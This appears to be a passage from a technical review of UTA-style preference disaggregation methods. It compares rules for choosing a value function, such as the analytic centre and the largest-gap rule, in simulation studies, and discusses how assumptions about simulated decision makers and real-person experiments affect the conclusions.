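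UTAMP1's results show that a smaller set of functions is not necessarily closer to the truth. With the concave curves, the true weights of all six criteria fell outside UTAMP1's ranges. For safety, the lowest weight in the range was 0.269, while the true weight was 0.25.

Extra information did not reliably improve the average of extreme solutions either. Beuthe and Scannella added 23 answers about strength of preference to the ranking produced by the straight-line formula. The range for one weight shrank from 0.086–0.280 to 0.150–0.237, and the other ranges narrowed too. But the average error in the marginal values rose from 0.0044 to 0.0068, and τ for all 353 projects fell from 0.911 to 0.904, though it rose on two shorter lists. This can happen because the midpoint of a range sometimes moves away from the true value as the range narrows. For example, if the true weight is 0.5 and the range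 narrows from 0.2–0.8 to 0.45–0.8, the midpoint moves from 0.5 to 0.625.

In their 2001 review, Beuthe and Scannella compared the main UTA variants on two sets of data, with and without ranking errors. They also simulated decision makers whose criteria interact, and concluded that UTA handles interactions effectively by adjusting its coefficients. This may be true on average but not for particular pairs of statements, such as the second commuter's two statements about seats, which no choice of coefficients can reproduce together.

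### Sixteen rules on 19,200 problems

Wójcik and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, on sorting instead of ranking. They varied the number of categories (two to five), criteria (three to nine), straight pieces per curve (one, three or five) and examples per category (three to ten). They generated 100 random problems for each of the 192 combinations. For seven of the sixteen rules, the table shows the percentage of new alternatives each put in the right category.

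| Rule | All problems | 3 examples per category | 10 examples per category | Straight lines | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic centre | 83.1 | 77.1 | 87.9 | 87.0 | 80.6 |
| Average of a uniform sample | 81.3 | 74.6 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 77.5 |
| Chebyshev centre | 81.0 | 74.2 | 86.4 | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Largest gap (like UTAMP1) | 79.0 | 70.7 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 75.1 |
| Gap plus smallest step (like UTAMP2) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 84.1 | 79.9 | 75.4 |
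| Average of extreme solutions | 77.0 | 67.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 70.3 |
| Highest total score for the examples | 67.8 | 58.8 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 64.8 |

The analytic centre came first in every column, and its leads were largest where information was scarce. Its lead over the largest-gap rule fell from 6.4 percentage points with three examples per category to 2.4 with ten, since more examples leave less room for the rules to differ.

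The number of examples and the number of linear pieces can also change the order of the methods. The average of extreme solutions did worse than the rule based on UTAMP2 with three examples per category but better with ten. It nearly matched the leading methods when the value functions were straight lines, because a criterion's weight then determines its whole curve. With five pieces it was 10 points behind the analytic centre, because it searches for the highest and lowest weights and lets the solver set the curve's shape between the endpoints.

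An analyst may gain as much from asking for a few more examples as from switching to a better rule. With five examples per category, the largest-gap rule was right 77.7% of the time, slightly more often than the analytic centre was with three.

UTAMP1 had been the worst of Beuthe and Scannella's three rules on the road projects, but here its sorting version did better than the other two. Sorting is a different task, so the studies do not strictly contradict each other. Another likely reason for the different result is that Wójcik and colleagues used random value functions, which often have very uneven steps, so raising the smallest step helped less.

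A single test can mislead even when the method of drawing functions stays the same. Wójcik and colleagues illustrate the rules with the environmental performance of 30 European cities, using nine as examples. The rule based on UTAMP2 misplaced one of the other 21 cities, while the Chebyshev centre misplaced four. Over all 19,200 problems, however, the Chebyshev centre beat the UTAMP2 rule by more than three points.

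The analytic centre misclassified only one city, Paris. It put Paris in the best category, as did 94% of a uniform sample of compatible functions, but the true function, which was also compatible, put it in the middle category.

### Comparisons for ranking and choice

In *Review and experimental comparison of ranking and choice procedures* (2022), Kadziński, Wójcik and Ciomek carried out a similar study of 35 procedures that turn pairwise comparisons into a single ranking or choice. Some procedures select one value function, while others build a ranking directly from the results for the whole compatible set. For choosing one alternative, they recommend looking at how often each alternative takes the best ranks. For a full ranking, the best procedures followed the most frequent pairwise orders or positions among the compatible functions.

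For the commuter, this advice favours Cheap or Fast depending on how many pieces the time curve has, so an analyst who follows it still has to decide how to count the functions.

Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2021), in *Scoring from Pairwise Winning Indices*, compared 15 ways of turning pairwise shares into a ranking. Their own method looks for an additive value function in which larger shares lead to larger gaps. Whenever a beats b with a share p(a,b) of at least 0.5, it requires

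U(a) − U(b) ≥ η × (p(a,b) − 0.5)

and makes η as large as possible. For the commuter with straight-line functions, Cheap has a share of 69% against Fast and must lead it by at least 0.19η, while RER must lead METRO1 by at least 0.5η because it wins under every compatible function.

One study simulated decision makers for problems with different numbers of alternatives and criteria, and measured the results with Kendall's τ. No method was best for every problem size, and the difference between the study's own method and the best one was never statistically significant. This doesn't prove the methods are equally good, since a test can miss a small difference, but all 15 methods start from the same shares, so large differences would be surprising. The study's method has the advantage of showing how much each criterion contributes to a score.

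Too few studies make such comparisons. Wójcik (2024), in *Experimental analysis of the properties of models and decision support methods*, complains that most articles introducing a new procedure show that it can be applied but don't compare it with existing ones. The thesis includes a comparison of 35 procedures and reports that methods based on sampled shares give the most robust results. A recommendation is robust in this sense if many compatible functions support it. Methods that choose recommendations by the same kind of share have a built-in advantage on this measure, so it is a poor test of whether they match the decision maker's preferences.

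Kamiński (2025), reviewing the thesis in *Recenzja rozprawy doktorskiej Michała Wójcika*, finds the experiments technically sound but the conclusions too strong. The results depend on assumptions such as the distribution of the parameters, and in Kamiński's view they apply only as far as the simulated cases resemble those the decision maker expects to face. Kamiński considers the procedure for comparing methods the more valuable contribution, which analysts could reuse with assumptions that suit their own problem.

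### How the simulated preferences affect the result

A remedy's score can depend heavily on how the researchers draw the true functions. For example, a remedy that always recommends Cheap over Fast is right for 69% of the invented commuters if their functions are straight lines drawn uniformly. It is right for only 28% of commuters who give the same ranking if the researchers instead draw uniformly from functions with three pieces for time.

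If the true functions are spread uniformly over the compatible set, the most frequent order of two alternatives is also the one most likely to be true, and the same holds for the most frequent category in a sorting problem. A procedure that follows these frequencies must therefore do best on average, so a simulation result showing this mostly reflects the assumption of uniformity.

In the sorting experiment, the true functions were distributed differently from the sampled compatible functions. One of Wójcik and colleagues' new rules follows the most frequent category for each alternative among the sampled functions, and on average 89.8% of those functions agreed with its choices. If the two distributions had matched, the rule would have been right about 89.8% of the time, and no other rule could have done better on average. It was right only 81.2% of the time. The analytic centre was right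 83.1% of the time, although fewer of the sampled functions (84.5%) agreed with its choices.

The true functions were therefore not distributed like the sample, possibly because Wójcik and colleagues set the category limits so that fixed shares of the alternatives fell into each category, whereas the sample allowed any limits compatible with the examples. They also tested equal numbers of alternatives from each category. The analytic centre's success depends partly on such details, and it might not be the best rule for people whose preferences are distributed differently.

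The experiment also gave every rule the same number of breakpoints as the true function, which a real analyst would not know. Between straight lines and five pieces, the preferences became more complicated and the fitted functions became more flexible, so the fall in accuracy combines both effects. It doesn't show whether an analyst should use one piece or five when a person's preferences are complicated.

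Researchers also commonly assume that every criterion matters. If they draw all the weights from a continuous distribution, the chance that a simulated person ignores a criterion completely is zero. This favours rules that give every criterion some weight. A simulation in which each person ignored half of the criteria could favour the criteria-selection method of Zhou and colleagues over the analytic centre.

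Most simulated decision makers also apply their value functions without mistakes, so the true function is always in the compatible set if the analyst has chosen the right family of curves. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* points out that experts are often inconsistent, and that UTA cannot detect this because a ranking is consistent by definition. A real person's mistake can leave the true function outside the set, so simulations without errors can't show whether the analytic centre would still do better than a method that allows for mistakes.

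### Real people

Studies with real decision makers avoid these assumptions about how preferences are distributed, but few exist. Thierry disagreed with where Prefcalc's first ranking placed the Renault 19 and the Honda, but those are only two judgments. The experiment in which 101 people ranked phone packages was larger, but it compared ways of choosing questions, not ways of choosing a value function.

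*Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) tested additive value functions on 30 people who compared mobile phone contracts. An eye tracker recorded how long they looked at each criterion, and the program recorded how long they took to answer. The method treats time spent looking at a criterion as a sign of its importance, and a slow answer as a sign that two contracts are close in value. In one version, the average response time for contracts a and b is proportional to

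e^(−c × |U(a) − U(b)|)

where c measures how strongly the person's speed depends on the difference. If c is 3, a pair that differs by 0.4 takes on average about 30% as long as a pair with equal values. The program can thus learn something about strength of preference without asking a harder question.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared this method with versions that used only one of the two signals and with a Bayesian method that used neither. They report that combining the signals gave value functions closer to the participants' actual preferences. The result suggests that real people reveal useful information besides their answers, but doesn't show which selection rule works best when the analyst has only a ranking. Slow answers can have other causes, such as distraction or an unfamiliar term in a contract.

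In an experiment with real people, researchers have no true value function to compare with, so they have to use further judgments from the same person, which may contain mistakes. If the person answers one comparison in ten wrongly at random, even a perfect value function will agree with only 90% of the answers. Asking the same questions twice helps researchers estimate this limit. With independent mistakes at that rate, the person's two answers to a question would agree 82% of the time, because both must be right (81%) or both wrong (1%). An analyst who found 82% agreement could therefore expect no method to exceed about 90%, unless the person remembered the first answers and repeated them.

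Small differences between rules are also hard to detect. Suppose one rule predicts real people's comparisons four percentage points more accurately than another, and the two rules disagree on a tenth of the comparisons. A four-point difference is about what separated the analytic centre from the largest gap in the sorting experiment. Researchers would need about 490 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, even if the comparisons were independent. With 30 participants, that is about 16 comparisons each, on top of those used to fit the functions.
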